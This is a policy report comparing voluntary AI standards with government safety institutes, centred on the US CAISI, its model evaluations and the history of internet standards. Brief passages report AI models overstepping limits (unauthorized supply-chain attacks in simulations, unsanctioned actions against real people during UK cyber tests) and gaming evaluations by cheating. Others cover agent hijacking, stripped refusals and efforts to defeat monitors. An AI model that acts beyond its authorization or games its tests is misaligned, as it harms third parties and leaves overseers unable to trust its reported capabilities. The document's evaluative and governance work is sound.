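# Technical standards or a government safety institute: how should AI safety be governed?

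## What do a technical standard and a government safety institute each do?

AI safety governance covers the rules, tests and institutions meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Proposals for it often include technical standards and AI safety institutes. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how something should be built, tested or managed. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate. Some policymakers and scholars hold that voluntary standards, like those that shaped the internet, can govern AI safety better than a dedicated government body. Others expect such standards to fail wherever safety costs money or national security is at stake, unless a public authority tests products and enforces the rules. The United States is this report's main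 case because its government turned a safety institute into a standards center.

### What counts as a standard

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The definition comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and is quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. Under a circular to US government agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), a standard may contain definitions of terms, dimensions, performance levels, test methods, formats for exchanging information and management practices, but not codes of ethics. That exclusion matters for AI, where statements of principle are plentiful. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and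 Yoo, 2025) points out that developers learn little about what to do from a principle such as fairness or transparency.

An interoperability standard lets separately built systems work together. The USB-C standard, for example, lets one company's cable fit another company's phone. NIST has an initiative to make interoperable AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to explain the difference between measurement standards and performance standards. A measurement standard gives the method for finding out how much pressure the pipe can take, while a performance standard sets the pressure it has to withstand before anyone may call it sound. A design standard would go further and prescribe copper of a certain gauge, which rules out a steel pipe that works just as well. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene,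 2025) gives AI examples of measurement and performance standards. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out methods for measuring how accurately a machine-learning system classifies things, and IEEE 7001 lays down testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

A management standard applies to an organisation's processes. A familiar example is ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for organisations that build or use AI. An auditor who certifies a firm examines its policies and procedures and how it carries them out, but the firm's product could still be dangerous.

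### From proposal to obligation

A single company can set a standard by winning the market. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, the computing platform of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which was at one point nearly indispensable for training advanced models. Most standards, however, come from standards bodies. Some are groups of companies, while others include academics and civil society. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year.

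Standards bodies differ in detail but follow much the same process. A participant proposes a piece of work, and if enough others want it, a committee or working group writes a draft. Members circulate the draft, object to parts of it and revise it until they broadly agree. The body then publishes the text, and firms choose whether to adopt it. OMB counts the result as a voluntary consensus standard in US policy only if the process is open to interested parties and no single interest dominates it. Participants must also have notice of meetings, time to review drafts, a fair way of settling conflicts and a route of appeal on procedure. Consensus means general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", so a body can approve a standard even if a minority still objects.

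Nobody has to adopt the published text, but a buyer can require it in a contract, an insurer can refuse cover to a firm that does not follow it, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent can treat an accepted industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. A 1995 law and OMB's circular tell US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing and regulations, instead of standards written only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. When an agency incorporates a standard by reference into a regulation, a text written by a private committee acquires the force of law. OMB therefore asks agencies to consider whether the people affected can get a copy. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) adds that treaties and pressure on countries to harmonise their rules can spread a nominally voluntary standard around the world.

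Even when a standard is binding, someone has to check whether products and organisations meet it. This checking is called conformity assessment. A manufacturer can vouch for its own product in a supplier's declaration, or an independent body can certify it. Accreditation is a further check that the certifier is competent. These checks help only if the standard covers what matters. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a coffee pot can meet a standard that covers only the electrical safety of its cord and still have a dangerous heating element.

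### Standards body, institute and regulator

A standards body publishes specifications, and a regulator can make rules binding and punish those who break them. A safety institute mainly tests models and tries to improve the science of testing them.

The US center is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its current name is the title of the NIST page that lists its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI".) The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also writes guidelines and works with other NIST staff to help industry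 develop voluntary standards. The page lists no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or impose a fine.

This fits its parent agency, NIST, whose work is to measure things and bring people together. NIST's *Conformity assessment* explains that the agency by law coordinates standards and conformity assessment across federal, state and local government. More than 400 people came to its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Its guidelines can look a lot like standards, but a government agency writes them and takes public comments on the drafts, whereas standards are agreed by consensus in a committee of interested parties.

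*Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (Nottingham, 2023) argues that bodies like the IETF regulate through architecture, shaping behaviour by limiting what is possible rather than by punishing people afterwards, as a government agency would. An internet standard is optional until nearly everyone uses it. After that, anyone who wants to be online has to follow it, even without an inspector. The argument is a good one for protocols but carries over less easily to safety, because a browser that ignores the web's protocols cannot load pages, whereas a model that fails a safety standard may run perfectly well. From here on, "regulator" means a public body with legal powers.

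### Five tasks and one requirement

Governing a risky product involves at least five tasks, and standards and institutes cover them unevenly.

| Task | What a standard offers | What a safety institute offers | What takes legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | Definitions and a threshold, if the parties agree on them | Technical advice | Applying the requirement to firms that reject it |
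| Measuring | A test method | Tests, and research on better ones | Access to a model when its developer refuses |
| Checking compliance | Criteria for an auditor | Evidence from its own tests | Making an outside check compulsory |
| Enforcing | Nothing of its own | Nothing of its own | Fines, recalls, orders to stop |
| Responding to incidents | A procedure | Analysis and a point of contact | A duty to report, orders to shut a system down |

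Suppose a rule says that a model must not materially help a novice attack computer networks. Before anyone can test for this, somebody has to decide who is a novice, what counts as an attack and how much help is "material". A standards committee can write these definitions, but how much extra risk the public should bear is a less technical matter. OMB recognises this difference in its circular, which says agencies should ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards for methods of measurement than to those based on less objective factors.

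The nearest real counterpart is a government benchmark. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. It measures what a model can do, which is not quite the same as what a novice can do with it. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it. The developer may decline, and crossing the threshold does not lead to a ban.

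The extra ability that a person gains from a model, which specialists call "uplift", is hard to measure. The direct way would be to give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary search tools, have both try to break into the same practice network, and compare how many succeed. A measurement standard could fix how long each group gets, what help the second group may use and how to score partial success. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on this kind of evaluation, was opened for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. Automated benchmarks, in which software sets a model tasks and scores the answers, need no human volunteers. Even for these, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

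Results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts of a 2025 biology experiment in which language models had not helped novices. It finds that the models had often given wrong advice, and that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. If cyber uplift behaves the same way, a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Somebody then has to keep running the tests, which an institute or a private evaluator can do but a written standard cannot.

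If the test shows that novices with the model succeed slightly more often, someone still has to decide whether the model passes. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish testing, which produces information, from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets a requirement. The developer could make that decision alone, but suppliers' declarations are generally for cases where the consequences of failure are low, where penalties exist for bad products, or where someone can pull those products off the market. The consequences are not low for a model that helps people break into networks, penalties would need a law, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This favours an outside check, but the outsider needs access, which the US center gets only by agreement.

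The choice of outside assessor also matters. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because they do not depend on developers for money, and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that this would take longer.

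Neither a standards body nor a safety institute has enforcement powers. If the model fails and the company releases it anyway, a standards body can do nothing, and an institute can at most make its findings known. A regulator can do more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires independent testing of children's products and backs this with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. Government purchasing gives weaker leverage. The US center has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation of AI during procurement. A government customer can refuse a model that does badly, but the company can still sell it to everyone else. Ordinary customers may not put much pressure on companies either. Cihon finds market forces too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices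 far removed from any sale. The cyber requirement has a similar problem, because the people whose networks a novice attacks are mostly not the people buying the model.

In October 2026 *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. They include monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The guidance centres on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If a novice told a model to attack a hospital's network, the attack would fall outside this definition because the model was instructed, though some of the practices might still be useful afterwards. NIST's wider work on incidents does include misuse, but its *Workshop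 on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something still to clarify. Agarwal and Nene find that in most jurisdictions no law requires anyone to report an AI incident.

### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The case for standards has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, standards replace the institute. Private bodies write the requirements and test methods, private evaluators do the testing and certifying, and customers, insurers and courts press companies to comply. In the weak form, standards come first and the institute supports them by developing measurement methods, running tests that need government expertise and bringing the parties together.

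Mueller and Yoo come close to the strong form, since they argue for private standards as the main way of governing AI. But they argue mostly against traditional regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and recent state laws, rather than a testing body without regulatory powers. They also call their proposal a "second-best" approach and want "strategic government support" for it, which an institute might well provide. The US center's duties, which include running evaluations and helping industry with its standards work, match the weak form.

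The choice between a technical standard and a government safety institute depends mostly on who can measure and check the safety of AI models. Private evaluators would need access to unreleased models, knowledge about hacking and weapons that governments often keep secret, and independence from the companies that pay them. Enforcement is difficult under both approaches, because neither a standards committee nor an institute without legal powers can force a reluctant company to comply.

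## What can a government AI safety institute do, and what limits it?

A government institute should find it easier than a private evaluator to get access to models, obtain secret information and stay independent. The US center, now three years old, has had good access to unreleased models, but its independence looks weaker than it did a year ago.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, and set it up inside NIST. FedScoop's July 2025 article *Kratsios* reports that over the next year the institute worked with industry, signed testing agreements with companies and ran evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024. NIST's list of the institute's publications from this early period covers a pre-deployment evaluation with the UK's institute, a second draft of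 guidelines and the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco.

Early in 2025, after the change of president, NIST staff feared that the agency would lose 497 posts and that little of the US AI Safety Institute would remain, according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, though the institute had worked through voluntary agreements.

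Three of the six duties Lutnick gave the center concern foreign countries: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The duties to sign agreements with developers and evaluate their models continued the institute's earlier work. None of the six contains the word "safety". Evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that seems to leave out more speculative dangers such as a loss of control over AI. But by October 2026 the center was helping to write the guidance on control incidents.

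A month after the renaming, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further than Lutnick, telling a technology industry audience that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency". He objected in particular to "x-risk evals", which test for dangers to humanity's existence. He said NIST should "go back to basics" by writing excellent standards and doing metrology, the science of measurement. Industry could then "do all the evals that they ever imagined". MeriTalk reports that he also wanted NIST to define what a good evaluation looks like and leave each industry to choose its own metrics. He gave finance as an example of an industry whose standards the government should not write.

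This division of labour has some merit. A bank knows better than NIST what error rate it can tolerate in a model that screens loans, and a common way of running tests would help it compare suppliers. The approach works less well for testing whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because no industry is an obvious customer for those tests and much of the expertise is secret. The White House seems to have recognised this. Its AI Action Plan, published the day before Kratsios spoke, recommended building national security evaluations and gave the center a role in them.

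By May 2026, ten months after Kratsios's speech, the center was doing more of the testing he had wanted NIST to leave to industry. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the center's total to that point as more than 40 evaluations. The government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

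CAISI's latest name, CAISSI, came from the president's vocabulary. Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies have been changing their wording to match, as Friesen explains in *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA page updated in November. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September, the day after the order. CAISI was renamed at about the same time, but its duties stayed the same almost word for word. Apart from the new terminology, the main difference is that NIST's list mentions "NIST staff" where Lutnick had named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. By contrast, Lutnick's 2025 change had moved the emphasis from safety to security and foreign competition.

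### What a test can do that a document cannot

Under the center's agreements, developers hand over models before release, and some of the models it had tested by May 2026 were still unreleased. Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is useful because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one for a user who gets around the refusal, and testers learn little about that ability from the refusal alone.

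The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give the center regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. An official who knows how real weapons programmes have failed could judge a model's advice against classified facts that a published standard could not include.

Outside testers sometimes find faults that a developer has missed. OpenAI's work with NIST on AI agents uncovered two new vulnerabilities, according to the company's account reported by CyberScoop. OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections would block them. Researchers then found a way to combine the flaws with a known technique for hijacking agents. An attacker who did the same could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the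 user on other websites where the user had logged in.

The center has no agreements with the developers of foreign models, but it can test those models if their weights are public. In July 2026 it published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. The center downloaded the public weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and checked how easily attackers could hijack the model or talk it into helping with something harmful.

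One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code, and the score is the share of available milestones the model reaches. The table gives percentage scores for GLM-5.2, two Anthropic models (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

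| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (public) | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
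| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer expert-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the American models on the science questions but far behind them on PortBench. The center wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained on its tasks. That may partly explain why the two results differ. Another reason is probably that the science questions have become too easy to separate good models from one another. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

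To combine the benchmarks, the center used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A lead of 400 points on the resulting scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of 200 points means about three times. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

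Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, and the center's findings on these were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it complied with all ten ExploitBench tasks the center gave it, which stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its refusals.

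To test the model fairly, the center checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. For the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, without which the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. A well-funded private laboratory could have done most of this, since the weights were free to download and most of the benchmarks were public. But it might have struggled to make the comparison with American models, because the center needed the developers' help to run the capability tests on versions with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

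The UK and US bodies worked together on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in between. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not manage to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average. (The US center's own report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between models deserve little weight.)

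The testers also tried Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the best models had done so in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

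All of that took a week, too little time for a committee that works by consensus to produce a document. The results gave network operators a few days' notice before the weights became public.

### Access by consent

The UK institute depends on developers' consent as much as the US center does. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Large developers have reasons to agree, since they get free help from specialists, as OpenAI did, and a reputation for taking care. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company expects its partnerships with both governments to help it manage risks in ways that build public trust.

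Those reasons are weaker for a company that expects to do badly. They would also weaken if an institute regularly embarrassed the firms that let it in. This second worry looks exaggerated so far, because UK AISI depends on companies' consent and has still published bad news about one of them at least once. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had authorized the attacks, and the model carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

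Testing also carries a danger that a written standard does not. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute has since changed its procedures. A fortnight before that disclosure, it had reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may not measure what the tester intended. An institute that handles dangerous models with weakened safeguards must pay for secure facilities and for staff who know how to contain an experiment.

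### Directors and reporting lines

In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. The White House pushed him out three days after he started, according to a *Washington Post* report that Slashdot (2026) reposted. The administration had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for months, and officials were uneasy about his time there. Some senior White House figures also hadn't known beforehand that he had been selected.

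Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over about a week later. He resigned in July, the second director to leave within three months (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took charge of the center. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

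Meanwhile the White House became more involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that in about April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him. It also reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A few weeks later an Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If these accounts are right, Kratsios, who wanted NIST to give up safety testing, now helps run the government's testing center.

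A temporary appointment that ends after three months may mean very little. Burns's removal is more significant because the reported objection was to his former employer. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies. If having worked for certain ones disqualifies candidates, the center has fewer experts to choose from.

### Has the center stopped publishing?

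The Associated Press also found that the center "has stopped publishing its research". In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to ask Kratsios and Cairncross to let the center publish as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press.

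NIST's list of publications does not fit the claim as worded. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the joint test of Kimi K3 followed six days later. The next item on the list covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. The guidance on incidents appeared in October, before the Associated Press story, and the draft on measuring uplift appeared in late November, after it. If officials did order a pause in June, it lasted less than six weeks for reports on Chinese models.

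Since the institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, all the evaluation reports on NIST's list seem to be about Chinese models. They cover several DeepSeek models as well as GLM and Kimi, and CAISI also reported on the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. American models appear only for comparison. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, many of them under its agreements with American developers, so the public has seen reports on only a small part of its work. This selectiveness began well before June 2026, so the reported order cannot be the whole explanation. Companies may have insisted on confidentiality for unreleased products, and some findings about weapons should stay secret. Still, an institute's promise to publish findings that developers do not control is worth less if it applies only to foreign developers.

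### Ten million dollars or fifty-five

The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year. That figure and another in circulation, $55 million, both come from the explanatory statement attached to the fiscal year 2026 spending bill, in which the appropriations committees direct how agencies should divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the relevant lines. Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science as a whole, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through the center.

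So $55 million is a minimum for all of NIST's work on AI, and $10 million is a maximum for the center under that direction. The $10 million is the better estimate of the center's budget, and is about 0.5 per cent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST. It may not be exact, because the center could also draw on staff and equipment that NIST pays for from other funds. The act gives the explanatory statement formal effect over the allocation of funds (Congressional Record, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* reports that President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026.

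That money covered the year to the end of September 2026. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the leaders of the House appropriations committee to fully fund NIST's AI work for the following year (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the people who inspect them. OpenAI may value the tests, and it may also prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

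### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest comparison to the US center. Like the US center, it dropped "safety" from its name, and it runs similar tests on many of the same companies' models. The Associated Press puts the US center's allocation at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies that the UK institute gets roughly $80 million a year. Britain spends this much even though nearly all the leading developers are American.

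The institutes' staffing reflects their funding. The Associated Press describes the US center as "tiny" and reports that people have been leaving. The British institute has specialised teams, including one that tries to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models. The British institute is also free to publish on subjects the US center has not covered, as the report on GPT-6 Astra shows.

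Access works much the same way in both countries. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute, according to UK AISI. A separate research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications. Such memoranda are normally statements of intent, not enforceable contracts, so the British institute, though better funded than the American one, has no more power to require access.

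The US center also has a weak legal basis. A commerce secretary changed its name and duties in a press release, and its current budget depends on a line in an explanatory statement that applies for one year. Several bills would establish the center in law, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for one that covers its work, the AI Security and Innovation Act. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but would not by itself require a company to hand over a model.

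Britain's experience suggests that an institute relying on voluntary access can still be well staffed and publish awkward results. The US center's troubles in 2026 came mostly from its own government, not from companies refusing to cooperate. But this is only one comparison, and the British government has no frontier companies as large as the American ones to protect. If it did, its institute might be less outspoken.

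### What White House control might mean

Critics of the new reporting lines told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The executive branch could politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts. The reported pause on publication and the removal of Burns support these concerns.

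Others see moving the center closer to the president as an opportunity, because it could bring attention and perhaps funding. With $10 million, an acting director and a place several layers down in the Commerce Department, the center is easy to ignore. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to move the center's leaders nearer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. Those leaders would also be harder to leave out of decisions like Executive Order 14409 if they sat in the White House. The order gave the new classified benchmark for cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and some officials thought this handed another group work that the center was already doing, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

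Both readings can be true, because influence inside government doesn't require credibility outside it. A minister or president can act on a private briefing from people he trusts, but businesses, foreign governments and the public need some reason to think that the opposite result would also have been published. That is especially hard to show for the center's reports on Chinese models, because their main finding, that American models are ahead, suits an administration that has told the center to help secure American dominance of AI standards. The reports have some protection against bias, since most of the benchmarks are public and anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests. The center also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

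Outsiders cannot repeat the center's work on unreleased American models, so readers have to rely on its independence. Most of its gain in influence has also yet to happen, since by early November it had neither a larger budget nor a permanent director. More money would show that the White House values the center, but a critical report on a new American model, like the one the UK institute published in September, would be better evidence that the White House does not interfere with the center's findings.

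## How did standards bodies govern the internet, and how secure did it become?

Standards bodies without legal powers wrote the internet protocols that billions of people now use, and people who want private standards to govern AI often point to this example. But the US government paid for much of the early work and kept control over one central part of the system until 2016. Engineers have still only partly repaired some of the worst security flaws in the original protocols.

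### Memos, working groups and running code

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started in 1969. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a design for joining separate networks, which became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets of data from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them back in order and replaces any that go missing.

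Researchers worked out these protocols in Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series of memos for proposing and criticising ideas. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) contrasts this practice with the more closed and formal procedures of the International Telecommunication Union. The IETF still publishes its standards as RFCs, though many RFCs contain only advice or information.

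Working groups chartered by the IETF's area directors draft and revise IETF standards. The working group then makes a last call for objections, and the IETF's steering group makes another. According to Crowcroft (2025), in *The IETF World of Standardisation*, it can take anywhere from one to 30 years to get from an idea to an RFC.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets standards without voting. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summarized its principle as "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means that a group's chair judges whether the group has dealt with the objections. Running code means that working software carries more weight than a complete design on paper. Participants speak for themselves and not for their employers, but *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* (Nottingham, 2024) warns that results still depend heavily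 on who participates. Three router makers who collaborate well will probably produce a standard that suits router makers, and anyone who joins later has to argue against an established consensus.

Tim Berners-Lee founded a separate body for the web, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), in 1994. Its members are mostly fee-paying organisations. Neither the W3C nor the IETF certifies products, so both depend on software makers to implement their standards. For the web, those are the companies that make the main browsers. In 2019 the W3C gave up control of HTML, the language of web pages, to a group that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla steer.

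The W3C's work on Do Not Track shows what can happen when a standard would cost its adopters money. From 2011 a working group tried to define a browser signal telling websites not to track the user. Advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree on what "track" meant, and websites that depended on advertising had no reason to obey the signal. The group closed in 2019. California has since required websites to honour a very similar signal, the Global Privacy Control, under its privacy law. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case the state brought partly because Sephora had ignored that signal.

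### How TCP/IP beat the governments' choice

Most governments wanted a system other than TCP/IP. In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a protocol to the body that set telecommunications standards, and its telephone engineers rejected it as too risky. Cerf, who had chaired the group, went to work with Kahn at ARPA. Several other members turned to ISO, which in 1977 formed a committee to write a complete set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

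*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how OSI stalled. Its first full meeting, in 1978, brought together dozens of delegates from ten countries, nearly all with commercial interests to protect. IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussions to suit IBM. Computer scientists wanted every packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committees settled the argument by including both designs in the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Each proposal also had to pass through four stages of drafting.

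Governments backed OSI anyway. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to require it in all computers they bought after August 1990, even though another part of the government had paid for TCP/IP. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments in almost every other country actively opposed the internet because they regarded it as a non-standard American technology.

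The OSI standards lost to TCP/IP because TCP/IP was already working and cost nothing. A company that wanted to build OSI equipment had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. ARPA had paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who took part in these events, gives more weight in *OSI* to TCP/IP's head start. People join a network to communicate, so they choose the one that already has the most users.

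This history is good evidence against letting governments choose technical standards by decree. It is weaker evidence for voluntary consensus, because OSI was the project with the open committees, while ARPA's engineers worked with a small community of contractors and had a single customer to satisfy. Russell makes this argument in his chapter *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). ARPA also used compulsion. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, and contractors who wanted to stay connected had to switch to TCP/IP. The IETF has never had that power. Nottingham writes that internet engineers cannot now set a "flag day" on which everyone changes over, because they lose control of a protocol once people have deployed it.

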